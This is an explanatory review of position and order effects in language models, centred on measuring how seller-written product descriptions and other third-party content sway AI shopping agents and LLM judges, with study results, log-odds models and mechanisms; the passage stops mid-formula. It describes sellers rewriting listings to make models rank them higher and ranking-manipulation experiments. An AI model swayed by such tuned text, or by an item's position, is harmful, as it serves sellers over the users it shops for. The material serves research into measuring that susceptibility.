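# Position and Order Effects When Measuring How Third-Party Content Sways Language Models

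## What is being measured, and why position matters

A position effect is a change in how often a language model picks an item, caused by moving the item to another place in a list, page or prompt while its text stays the same. Position effects make it harder to measure how much third parties can sway a model through wording. Moving a product up a list and improving its description both make the model pick it more often, so researchers cannot tell from the number of picks alone which change caused the increase.

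Third-party content is text that the model reads and that neither the user nor the developer wrote, such as product listings, web pages and reviews. The people who write it have reasons to tune it. *E-GEO* (2025) tested one of the easiest methods a seller could use, a one-sentence request to a chatbot to rewrite a product description so that a language model would rank it higher. When GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the rewriting, products rose by a little over half a place on average. *Toolflation* (2026) describes the same situation among software tools that AI agents call. Each tool has a seller agent, which is told that its objective is to win more selections in the next round and that it may replace or keep the tool's description.

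AI assistants that complete purchases by themselves are still a small part of retail. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle the transaction. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026, according to New York Times reporting cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier.

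### Susceptibility without a correct answer

Suppose a user asks an assistant to buy "a good office lamp", with no other instructions. The assistant reads several listings, each written by a different seller, and buys one lamp. Then one seller rewrites its description without changing the lamp, its price or its ratings. Is the assistant now more likely to buy that lamp?

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested models in ACES, a mock online shop stocked with Amazon listings, eight to a category, such as office lamps. The prompt asked the model to find "a good" product for someone with no particular requirements. In some tests, the eight listings were identical except that one cost 1% less, so there was a right answer. GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheaper listing in 9.3% of these trials, so its error rate was 9.3%. When the listings differ, a request for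 a good lamp doesn't give us a way to count errors, because an assistant could reasonably buy a bright lamp one day and a cheap one the next.

Susceptibility therefore has to be measured by comparing two versions of the same lamp. The treated item is the lamp with its text changed to make the model favour it, and the control version is the lamp with its original text. An item's choice share is the fraction of runs in which the model picks it. Susceptibility is the change in that share, or in the log-odds explained below, that the new text causes. A rival lamp would be a poor control because it would also differ in price, brand and reviews.

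In ACES, Allouah and colleagues ran the buying model 200 times on the original listings from eight sellers, then randomly chose one seller that had made at least one sale. A second model, acting for that seller, rewrote the product description under instructions not to invent features, and the researchers ran the buying model another 200 times. With GPT-4.1 as the buyer, the choice share for the office lamp rose by 16.3 percentage points. However, the rewrite made no statistically significant difference in three quarters of the pairings of buying model and product category. A susceptibility figure applies to one text, one model and one set of competitors, so quoting it as a trait of the model is risky.

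The same logic applies outside shopping. In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, Usman (2026) gave models two mirrored sets of posts about remote work, one leaning towards the office and one towards working from home. The models then chose between an office-centred policy (scored 0), a hybrid one (1) and a remote-centred one (2). Usman defines susceptibility as the average difference in score between the paired contexts, and says this measure does not assume that any particular policy is right.

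Because of that agnosticism, the measure also counts reasonable shifts as susceptibility. If the lamp's new description mentions for the first time that the lamp can be dimmed, a sensible buyer might well change its mind, and the whole shift would count. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) acknowledge the same limitation in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, their audit of sales phrases. For a claim such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers", they measure the effect of the information and its presentation together, and they do not take the result as proof of an irrational bias. Whether a model should have moved is a separate judgment that someone has to make by reading the text.

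### Position and order

Position means the place of one item, and order means the arrangement of all the items. With two lamps the distinction hardly matters, since there are two positions and two orders. With eight lamps there are eight positions and 40,320 orders, of which 5,040 put the treated lamp first. Moving that lamp to the top also shifts some of the others, so "the effect of first place" is an average over the arrangements of the other seven lamps.

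Position tends to matter more when the model has little else to base its choice on. Buecheler and colleagues showed models pairs of products matched on price, rating and specifications, added a sales phrase to one product in each pair, and put each product first equally often. GPT-4o picked the first option in 56.3% of all trials, but in about 65% of those where the phrase had little effect. A model choosing from a page of broadly similar lamps for a shopper who wants "a good office lamp" seems closer to the trials where the phrase had little effect.

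Balancing the order can also make position bias look like indifference. In the same audit, Llama-3.1-8B picked the first option about 97% of the time. If each product is listed first in half the trials, a model like that gives each a choice share close to 50%, even though it is choosing almost entirely by position.

### Log-odds and the two-item choice model

Percentage points are an awkward unit for influence because a share cannot exceed 100%. A lamp chosen 50% of the time can gain 30 points, but one chosen 90% of the time can gain at most 10, however good its new description. Log-odds have no upper limit. If the model picks an item with probability *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A share of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, 73% to 1, 88% to 2 and 95% to 3. Shares below 50% have negative log-odds. Log-odds of *x* convert back to a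 share of 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)).

An influence that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds moves the share most in the middle of the range and least near 0% and 100%. Allouah and colleagues estimated that a badge reading "Overall Pick" adds 0.802 to the log-odds for GPT-4.1. That takes a product from a 10% share to 19.9%, a gain of about 10 points. The same increase would take a product from 50% to 69%, a gain of 19 points.

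Now take two lamps that are equally attractive until one seller rewrites its description. Let *t* be the pull of the new text and *d* the pull of first place, both in log-odds. The chance that the model picks the treated lamp is

$$P(\text{treated lamp, listed first}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(t+d))}$$

$$P(\text{treated lamp, listed second}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(t-d))}$$

The second line subtracts *d* because the rival now comes first and gets the advantage of that position. With *t* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, the treated lamp wins 82% of runs when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. With the same *d* and *t* = 0, meaning the rewrite has no effect, it wins 62% and 38%. A negative *d* means the model leans towards the second item.

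If the lamps were not equally attractive to begin with, *t* is the whole gap between the treated lamp and its rival. Susceptibility is then the change in *t* when the new text replaces the old.

With measurements in both orders, *t* is half the sum of the two log-odds and *d* is half their difference. One order cannot separate the two quantities. A share of 62% in first place fits a persuasive text with no position effect (*t* = 0.5, *d* = 0) and an inert text with a position effect (*t* = 0, *d* = 0.5) equally well. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a replication of seven political science studies, makes the same point about comparisons between pairs of statements, where the position effect can be identified only by asking in both orders.

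The core of this algebra is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the log-odds that one item beats another equal the difference between their strengths (*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, 2025). Davidson and Beaver added a term for order in 1977. Sports statisticians use it for home advantage, which *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* represents as a constant, exp(*d*) in the notation used here, that multiplies the home team's strength. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) apply the model to language models that judge pairs of answers, with a separate *d* for each judge. They collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges in both orders. Buecheler and colleagues use a closely related model, with an added term for price, as a cross-check. Their position variable is 1 when the product with the phrase comes first and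 0 when it comes second, so its coefficient corresponds to 2*d*, which can easily lead to a factor-of-two error when comparing figures across papers.

The model assumes that the advantage of first place, *d*, is the same for every text. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) questions the equivalent assumption in chess, since stronger players may benefit more from playing white. A strong description may likewise benefit more from first place than a weak one.

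### Chance variation between runs

An assistant given the same request and the same list twice may buy two different lamps. Language models usually pick each word at random from a set of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick the less likely words. A temperature of 0 should in principle remove this randomness, but in practice it often does not. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that AI agents' success rates varied between runs with identical settings even at temperature 0, in some cases by more than at a higher temperature.

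This kind of chance variation shrinks with more runs. If the runs are independent, a choice share near 50% from 200 runs has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such shares has a standard error of about 5 points. Quadrupling the number of runs would halve both. A position effect does not shrink with more runs, because it biases the choice in the same direction every time the lamp is in that position.

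To tell the two apart, researchers repeat the same order and count how many choices change, then change the order and count again. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) reports results on BBQ, a test for social stereotypes in question answering. In some base models, swapping the options changed 38–73% of choices, while repeating the same order changed at most 4.2%. *JEV versus LLMs* tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. Identical requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time, while swapping the order changed the winner in 8.5–8.8% of pairs.

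Other models change their answers so often when a prompt is repeated that changing the order adds little. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten models grade film reviews on a five-step scale, and compared running the same prompt twice with reversing the scale. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, repetition changed none of the grades and reversal changed 10.5%. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, repetition changed 16% and reversal 21%, a difference too small to be statistically significant, and results for three more models were also inconclusive. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found a similar contrast between two models. Jev's answers were steady until the order changed, while GLM-5.3-Flash lost 42.1% of its initially correct answers under repetition and only 5.9 percentage points more under reordering. Of the three closed models in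 *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), two changed their answers about as often on a repeat as on a reordering.

An order effect is easy to overstate without the repeat runs. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Bito, Ren and He, 2025) had Llama 3.3 70B rank films from a list and then from the same list reversed. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.67 for ten films and 0.47 for thirty, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Neither of the paper's two consistency measures involves rerunning an unchanged list, so some of the disagreement may be chance. Order also does not always matter. When Usman showed Llama 3.2-3B the same 50 posts in opposite arrangements, the average decision moved by a statistically insignificant 0.06 on the three-step scale.

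A count of changed choices also leaves out their direction. Two studies in *JEV versus LLMs* had similar rates of change (8.8% and 8.5%) but very different position effects. In one, the model favoured the second statement by about 3.6 percentage points. In the other, the changes largely cancelled out, leaving a lean of 0.3 points towards the first. This net lean is the main risk when measuring susceptibility, because it can raise or lower the treated lamp's share.

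Suppose the assistant leans towards first place with *d* = 0.5, and the seller's rewrite has no effect. If a researcher tests the old description in second place and the new one in first, the lamp's share will rise from 38% to 62%, and the researcher will attribute the increase to the wording. If the placements are reversed, a rewrite with a real pull of *t* = 1 will appear to do nothing, because the lamp's share will be 62% both before and after. Ten thousand more runs with the same placements would narrow the error bars without correcting either result.

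## Position effects in reading and judging

Researchers use "position bias" for four different tendencies. A model may favour items near the start of its input (primacy), favour items near the end (recency), neglect items in the middle, or favour a label, such as "A", wherever the item with that label appears.

An experimenter can identify a model's position bias by moving one item through every position, keeping all the wording the same, and plotting how often the model picks or uses the item. The curve falls from the start if the model favors early items (primacy), rises towards the end if it favors late ones (recency), and forms a U if it neglects the middle. A U can only show up in a list of at least three items. Even then, a choice task can't distinguish neglect of the middle from a preference for both ends, because choice shares add up to 100% and extra picks at the ends leave fewer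 for the middle. A question with a known answer can distinguish them, because a model that does no better with the answer in the middle of its input than with no input at all is getting nothing from the middle.

Label preference needs a different test, because option A normally comes first. The experimenter either shuffles the letters, so that the list might run C, A, D, B, or removes them.

### Lost in the middle

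The best-known measurement of the U-shaped curve comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave each model 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages per question. Only one passage contained the answer, and the others were the most relevant passages a search system could find that did not. They then moved the answer passage to different positions and counted how often the model's output contained a correct answer. With 20 passages, accuracy was as follows:

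| Model | Answer 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 31.5% |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 22 points lower with the answer in the tenth passage than in the first, and slightly lower than it did with no passages. The other models' scores varied less with position. LongChat showed mostly primacy, with a small recovery at the end, and Claude-1.3 showed a shallow U of about four points.

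Some of this could be sensible behaviour, because search engines put the best results first and a model may have learned to trust the top of a list. To test this, Liu and colleagues shuffled the other passages and told the models that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the answer came first and rose slightly when it came later, but the accuracy curve was still U-shaped.

They also asked models to find the value paired with a given key in a list of up to 300 pairs of random strings, which had no meaning to interpret. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect throughout. GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position, but reached 100% when the researchers put the key both before and after the list. Putting the question both before and after the Wikipedia passages barely changed the results on that task.

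The U appears in some models and tests but not others. In Liu and colleagues' tests of Llama-2, the 7-billion-parameter version showed only a recency effect, while the 13- and 70-billion versions showed a U. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-context tests, placed the answer at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Models mostly did best when the answer was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with it in the middle than at the start.

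### Preference for a label

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on multiple-choice exams. On 1,000 questions with the right answers spread evenly over the four letters, Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Moving every right answer to A raised Llama-30B's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, which put it ahead of GPT-3.5-Turbo under the same arrangement.

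That result alone doesn't show whether the model favors the letter A or the first option. So the researchers measured how much each model's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer, as a standard deviation across A, B, C and D. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, the standard deviation was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that any letter could appear in any position, only lowered it to 5.1, while removing them lowered it to 1.0. So most of this model's apparent position bias was a preference for certain letters.

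By contrast, Llama-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced bias without letters. In two Llama-2 models the bias grew slightly on some exams, which suggests that preferences for certain letters and for certain positions had partly cancelled each other out. Removing letters also changes how the model answers, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the letters. The open models no longer produced a letter, so the researchers had to compare the probabilities of whole answers instead.

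In *Hearing the Order*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the letter-removal test on models that take audio as well as text, and found that removing the letters did not consistently reduce bias. When they moved the right answer through positions A to D, accuracy shifted by about 5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and by nearly 24% for Phi-4-Multimodal. Gemini generally favoured D and Phi-4 often favoured A. Voxtral-Mini-3B avoided D in written questions but preferred it in spoken ones, so a single model's preference can depend on the format.

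### Order reversal in model judges

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. The answers are short enough to read easily, so a position effect here has more to do with how the model weighs information than with how it finds it.

In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT and GPT-4 judge answers from Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT to 80 questions. When ChatGPT judged, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons with its answer first and 82.5% with its answer second. When GPT-4 judged, Vicuna won 51.3% when first and 23.8% when second. The prompt told both judges not to let the order affect them. If ties count as losses, ChatGPT's verdicts give a *d* of roughly −2.6 in the previous section's two-item model, about five times the size of the lean in the examples there.

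Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made the comparison harder by using pairs of very similar answers, which they produced by having GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude-v1 for 23.8%. When a verdict changed with the order, it nearly always favoured whichever answer came first. The researchers then renamed the two assistants in the prompt to separate the effect of position from the effect of the name. GPT-4's results hardly changed. Claude-v1 went from favouring the first answer in 75.0% of pairs to favouring it in 11.2% and the second in 28.7%, so much of its apparent preference for the first answer was a bias towards the name "Assistant A".

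GPT-3.5 favoured the first answer in this study, while ChatGPT, which ran on a version of GPT-3.5, favoured the second in the other. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues also shifted GPT-3.5's preference from the first answer to the second by adding three example judgments to the prompt. The direction of a position bias measured with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to its direction with another.

Both studies found that order matters most when the answers are close in quality. Swapping the answers changed GPT-4's verdict on 46.3% of questions when it compared Vicuna with ChatGPT, but on only 5.0% when it compared Vicuna with the much weaker Alpaca-13B. The effect also varies by subject. In the MT-Bench study, 86% of verdicts on maths and coding questions stayed the same after the swap, compared with 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities.

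### Newer models

Besides reversing the grading scale, the film-review study by Wang and colleagues rearranged the 25 graded reviews that the prompt gave as examples. The researchers changed the order of the examples or placed them before, after or on both sides of the review to be graded. Across the three placements, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its grade for 61.5% of reviews and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 13.5%. Putting the examples last lowered Sonnet's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

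Some of these changes may be random. Wang and colleagues attribute them all to the arrangement because they ran the models at temperature 0, but that setting doesn't reliably remove randomness, and a count over three placements has more chances to register a change than a count over two. Chance cannot explain Sonnet's result, because Sonnet changed no grades when the researchers repeated a prompt at a higher temperature. The tests ran with reasoning switched off, so they don't show whether a model that thinks before answering does better.

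The order of the input also affects longer writing. In *Characterizing Positional Bias in Large Language Models*, Schilcher, Karasin and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe every topic in a list. Rearranging the list changed the structure and coherence of the descriptions, and some models dropped topics or reordered them.

### Tampered ML: reasoning models that read both orders

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested whether reasoning models can recognise a flawed experiment. They took experiments from 981 machine-learning papers and wrote each one up as a proposal. They then made a copy with one deliberate flaw, such as a metric that doesn't match the claim. The typical proposal was about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changed 2% of them. They showed a model both versions and asked it to pick the sounder one, once with the original first and once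 with it second.

The researchers scored the 1,858 pairs in two ways. Per-order accuracy counts each presentation separately, so guessing scores 50%. Both-orders accuracy counts a pair as correct only when the model picks the original both times, so guessing scores 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9% on both-orders accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 66% per order but only 43% in both orders, because it got 871 pairs right in exactly one order. GPT-5.5 got 261 pairs right in exactly one order, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 258.

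These figures overstate how often order would matter in ordinary use. The researchers had removed pairs that some models solved in both orders, and expert reviewers' verdicts on a sample imply that about 14% of the pairs lack a clear flaw. The researchers also mostly ran each order once, so some of the inconsistency is chance. But chance would produce about as many successes in one order as in the other, and the successes were uneven. When a model got only one order right, the original often came first in that order, because the model tended to choose the first proposal whether or not it was the flawed one.

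Ebadian and colleagues tested whether the one-order successes were just lucky picks of the first option. They had Claude Opus 4.7 compare the reasoning behind each success with a description of the planted flaw. In 85.5% of 8,781 cases, the reasoning identified the flaw and correctly explained why it mattered. For Opus 4.6, which had a strong lean, the figure was 92.0%. The researchers conclude that the successes were rarely due to luck.

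The models do seem to have usually understood the flaw, but the audit is weaker evidence that they chose because of it. The two proposals differ in little besides the flaw, so a model that already favoured the first would find the flaw the most obvious objection to the second. Some models also criticised a design choice when the proposals were in one order and defended it when they were in the other, which is consistent with a model's existing preference affecting how much weight it gives a flaw.

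Position left traces even when it didn't change the answer. The researchers looked only at pairs that a model got right in both orders, and compared its stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. With the original second, several models reported lower confidence and reasoned for longer. The pattern was strongest in the Claude Opus models, visible in GPT-5.5 and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. (Gemini reported high confidence every time, so its confidence figures carry no information.)

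The researchers conclude that longer reasoning alone doesn't account for the drop in confidence. If it lowered confidence by uncovering more doubts, reasoning should not be longer on pairs where confidence stayed the same. It was still significantly longer on those pairs for GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and three of the Opus models. In susceptibility tests, then, identical choices in both orders don't prove that position had no influence.

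On 1,000 of the pairs, every model with adjustable reasoning effort scored higher in both orders as the effort rose, with diminishing gains. Showing the proposals one at a time and asking for a score out of 100 removes order entirely, but it made every model less accurate, by 4 to 19 percentage points compared with per-order accuracy. Opus 4.6 lost the least, as expected, because order had hurt it the most.

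### How position acts inside the model

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token's internal representation with a weighted average of other tokens' representations. Most chat models use causal attention, in which a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The model produces its next word from the last token's representation, so the influence of any piece of text depends on how much information from it reaches that token.

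Suppose each of three tokens gives equal weight to itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the last token contains a third of each. In the second layer, it averages three representations. All three contain some of the first token, two contain some of the second, and only one contains any of the third, so the shares become 61%, 28% and 11%. Earlier text gains share because it has more paths to the last token. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that with attention alone, and under mild conditions, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added.

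Real models don't collapse in this way, and the main reason seems to be residual connections, which add each layer's result to the existing representation instead of replacing it. If each layer in the example keeps half of the old representation, the shares after two layers become 32%, 24% and 44%, so even three tokens and two layers produce a U, with the middle token contributing least.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived the general shape for long texts. For *H* layers of equal-weight causal attention without residual connections, the influence of text a fraction *x* of the way through the input is

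$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With one layer, a token's influence on the output is the same at every position. With two layers, it is 2.3 a tenth of the way through the input, 0.7 at the halfway point and 0.1 at nine tenths. Residual connections add a spike at the last token, which makes the curve a lopsided U. Chowdhury measured the same shape in an untrained 24-layer network.

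That spike is a single token wide, and in Liu and colleagues' test the last tokens belonged to the question, not the last passage. The spike alone therefore can't explain why models used the last passage well. Chowdhury found that in the trained network the spike had spread backwards and smaller peaks had appeared at the boundaries between documents.

Position encoding, the method by which a model keeps track of word order, is another source of recency. One version, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from the attention between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them. Another, RoPE, rotates the representations by an angle that depends on position, which also tends to weaken distant links, though more gently. Wu and colleagues worked out how a distance penalty competes with causal attention. With *t* layers and a penalty of *m* per token, the greatest influence comes from text about

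$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

tokens before the end. With 24 layers and *m* = 0.1, that is about 228 tokens back. Doubling the layers doubles the distance, while raising *m* to 0.5 shortens it to 37.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, combined causal attention, which shifts influence towards the start, with residual connections and position encoding, which shift it towards the end. They estimated the strength of the residual connections in each layer of trained models, then compared the resulting curves with the measured influence of each token. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average mismatch was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for attention alone. Chowdhury objects that strengths estimated from trained models can't show that the U shape comes from architecture rather than training, so he used random weights.

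### Which causes researchers have tested

Removing RoPE from Chowdhury's untrained network left the U-shaped curve almost unchanged, so the curve doesn't require position encoding. However, he measured how strongly a small change in each token would affect the output, and he doesn't claim that this equals retrieval accuracy.

Experiments show that training data can move behaviour away from this starting point. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find the matching item in a list of eight. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere, deeper networks favoured early items more, and position encoding reduced this bias, as the theory implies. But a U appeared only when the training data put the match at the first or last place and the network had a position encoding. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a later paper with the same main title as Liu and colleagues' study, reports that position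 effects also depend on the training task. Models trained from scratch to recall a whole list did so almost perfectly. Models trained to recall its most recent items showed recency, and models trained on both tasks together showed the U.

Training can also improve a model's use of information in the middle of its input. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes further training of Mistral-7B on questions whose answers lay in short segments of long inputs, intended to teach the model that any position can matter. The resulting model lost much less information from the middle. So the architecture creates an initial position bias, and the training data largely determines how much of it remains.

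Instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, is a less likely cause of the U-shaped pattern. Liu and colleagues suspected it because its training data often puts the instructions first, but MPT-30B showed the pattern both before and after that training. The gap between its best and worst positions shrank from nearly 10 points to about 4.

These experiments all concern finding or recalling information, so they don't explain why a judge leans towards one of two short texts that it has plainly read. The cause of label preference is also unsettled. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found that Llama models of different sizes favoured different letters despite having learned from the same data, so the data alone can't determine which letter a model favours. Ebadian and colleagues suggest that the lean in *Tampered ML* occurs because reading the flawed proposal first distorts how the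 model judges the original, but they have not tested this.

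## Position effects when agents choose products, sources and offers

An AI agent that shops for someone works in stages, and position can matter at each one, whereas a model judging two answers sees both at once. For example, the agent searches for office lamps, gets back a ranked list or a web page with a grid of listings, and opens only some of the product pages. If it then contacts the sellers, their offers arrive at different times. A lamp near the top of the search results can still lose because a rival's offer arrived sooner, so an experiment that only changes the lamp's position in a list will miss the effect of when offers arrive.

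Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, made an early attempt to separate the effect of position from other reasons a model might recommend a product. They collected manufacturers' web pages for 50 kinds of product, eight brands of each, and asked models for a recommendation that covered all eight. A product scored 8 for being mentioned first and 1 for being mentioned last. Because a famous brand might also have a better page, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each page to describe the rival products. They then paired names with pages at random, shuffled the order, and tested how much the score varied with the name, the page and the position. The influence of each factor differed considerably between models.

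Order of mention is a rough proxy for choice, however, because a model that has to cover all eight products may list them in the order it read them without preferring the first. Later experiments had the agent pick one item.

### Rows and columns on a shop page

The mock shop in ACES shows the agent a screenshot of eight listings in two rows of four, and the agent puts one in the basket. Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories. They shuffled the listings each time, so that no product was systematically better placed than another, and randomly varied the prices, ratings, review counts and badges.

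They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, which extends the two-item model to longer lists. Each listing *i* has a score *U*, which adds up the effects of its row, column, price, rating, reviews and badges, plus a constant for the product's own appeal. The chance that the agent picks it is

$$P(\text{item } i) = \frac{\exp(U_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{8}\exp(U_k)}$$

Placing a product in the top row instead of the bottom row added 1.224 to its score with Claude Sonnet 4, 1.045 with GPT-4.1 and 0.344 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The formula converts the row and column estimates into the share of choices each position would get if all eight products were identical. Without a position effect, each share would be 12.5%.

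| Model | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| | Bottom | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| | Bottom | 13.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13.1% | 8.1% | 20.1% | 17.1% |
| | Bottom | 9.3% | 5.8% | 14.3% | 12.1% |

All three models chose products in the top row more often, but the effect of the column varied. The top-left corner was by far the best position with GPT-4.1 but the worst in the top row with Claude, while Gemini chose products on the right more often. Testing the treated lamp in the top-left corner would therefore give it a large advantage with GPT-4.1 and almost none with the other two models.

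The analysis estimates one row effect and one set of column effects for each model, so it assumes that a model's column effects are the same in both rows. It also pools the eight categories. The shares in the table are therefore averages, and the pattern for a single category, such as lamps, could differ.

Allouah and colleagues also calculated that a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could raise the price by 113% with Claude, 91% with GPT-4.1 and 17% with Gemini before losing the sales it had gained. But sellers often pay for a prominent place, and paid listings carry a "Sponsored" badge that lowers their score. The badge subtracted 0.248 with GPT-4.1, a small part of the top row's 1.045 advantage, but the 0.263 it subtracted with Gemini was most of an advantage of only 0.344.

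### When the model changes

Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the finished Gemini 2.5 Flash while Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper. The researchers reran the shop with the same products, varying only the positions. The top-row effect was −0.071 in the preview version, a slight lean towards the bottom row, and 0.586 in the finished version. With identical products, the top row's combined share would rise from 48% to 64%. The change is better described as a new top-row preference than as a reversal, because the preview version's lean was so small.

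The product picked most often also changed between versions in some categories. Among office lamps, the preview version most often picked one from TORCHSTAR and the finished version one from SUNMORY.

A model's position effects can also change while its name stays the same. The researchers ran the full experiment in early August 2025 and again in late September. Claude and GPT-4.1 gave nearly the same estimates both times, but Gemini's top-row effect rose from 0.344 to 0.659. A position estimate can go out of date in under two months, so if a researcher tests an old description in August and a new one in September, the position effect may have changed between the tests.

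Those models are now well behind the best available. In a later poster featuring Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, Allouah and colleagues report that position effects still differ between models, so the same product ranking does not affect them all in the same way.

### Lists without a page

The models may have favored certain areas of the grid because of how they process screenshots. Allouah and colleagues tested this by giving them the same products as a plain text list in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data.

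Position still affected the models' choices. Claude's odds of choosing the first item were 7.5 times its odds of choosing the eighth, and the odds declined almost steadily down the list. If the products were identical, Claude would choose the first 30% of the time and the eighth 4%. GPT-4.1 was also most likely to choose the first item, with odds 2.9 times those of the eighth, and had smaller peaks at the third and fifth. Gemini was most likely to choose the third item, with odds about twice those of the eighth, though the researchers ran it on 100 pages per category instead of 500.

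Claude's position bias depended heavily on the interface. In the web page's grid, it favored the top-left corner least of the positions in the top row, but in the list it strongly preferred the first item, even though the products and the random variation in their prices and ratings were the same. Nobody could have predicted its bias in the list from its bias on the web page.

However, the two versions differ in more than layout. The grid prompt told the model to explain its reasoning before choosing, including how each product performed. The list prompt asked for a product number first and a brief reason afterwards, so the model could choose before comparing the products in writing. The list items were also numbered from 1 to 8, so a preference for the label "1" would look the same as a preference for first place. The list experiment still rules out images as the sole cause of the position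 effects, as intended.

### Telling the model to ignore position

If a model follows instructions, the simplest remedy is to tell it to ignore a product's position. Allouah and colleagues added the sentence "Do not be influenced by the position of the product" and a list of the attributes the model should use.

In the grid, the top-row effect fell from 1.250 to 1.039 for Claude, from 1.076 to 0.977 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.659 to 0.420 for Gemini. With identical products, the models would still choose the top row 74%, 73% and 60% of the time. Claude's drop appears statistically significant, although the paper describes it as insignificant. Each of the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.045, so the drop of 0.211 is more than three times the standard error of the difference. The instruction probably reduced the effect for Claude, but not by much. In the text list, the first item's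 advantage over the last fell from 2.010 to 1.947 for Claude and from 1.078 to 0.743 for GPT-4.1.

Another sentence, "The user is price sensitive", had a much larger effect. With both sentences in the prompt, the top-row effect fell to 0.602 for Claude and 0.616 for GPT-4.1. For Gemini it became −0.206, meaning Gemini favoured the bottom row. In the text list, GPT-4.1's preference for the first item over the last almost disappeared.

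Price also came to affect the models' choices far more, so the top row's value in money terms fell even more sharply than these numbers show. In the September runs, the top row was worth a price increase of about 105% with Claude and 97% with GPT-4.1 before the change, and about 11% and 7% afterwards. Giving a model a reason to choose seems to work better than forbidding it to use a bad one, which fits the earlier finding that position matters most when little else separates the options. Position estimates from a vague request, such as one for "a good lamp", may therefore not carry over to a more specific one.

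### Which pages the agent opens

ACES puts everything the agent needs on one page. On a real shopping site, search results often show only a title, price and rating, and the agent has to open a listing to read the rest. Position can therefore affect both which listings the agent opens and which of those it buys.

If an agent only buys products whose pages it has opened, the choice share is the product of two probabilities:

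$$P(\text{buy}) = P(\text{open}) \times P(\text{buy} \mid \text{open})$$

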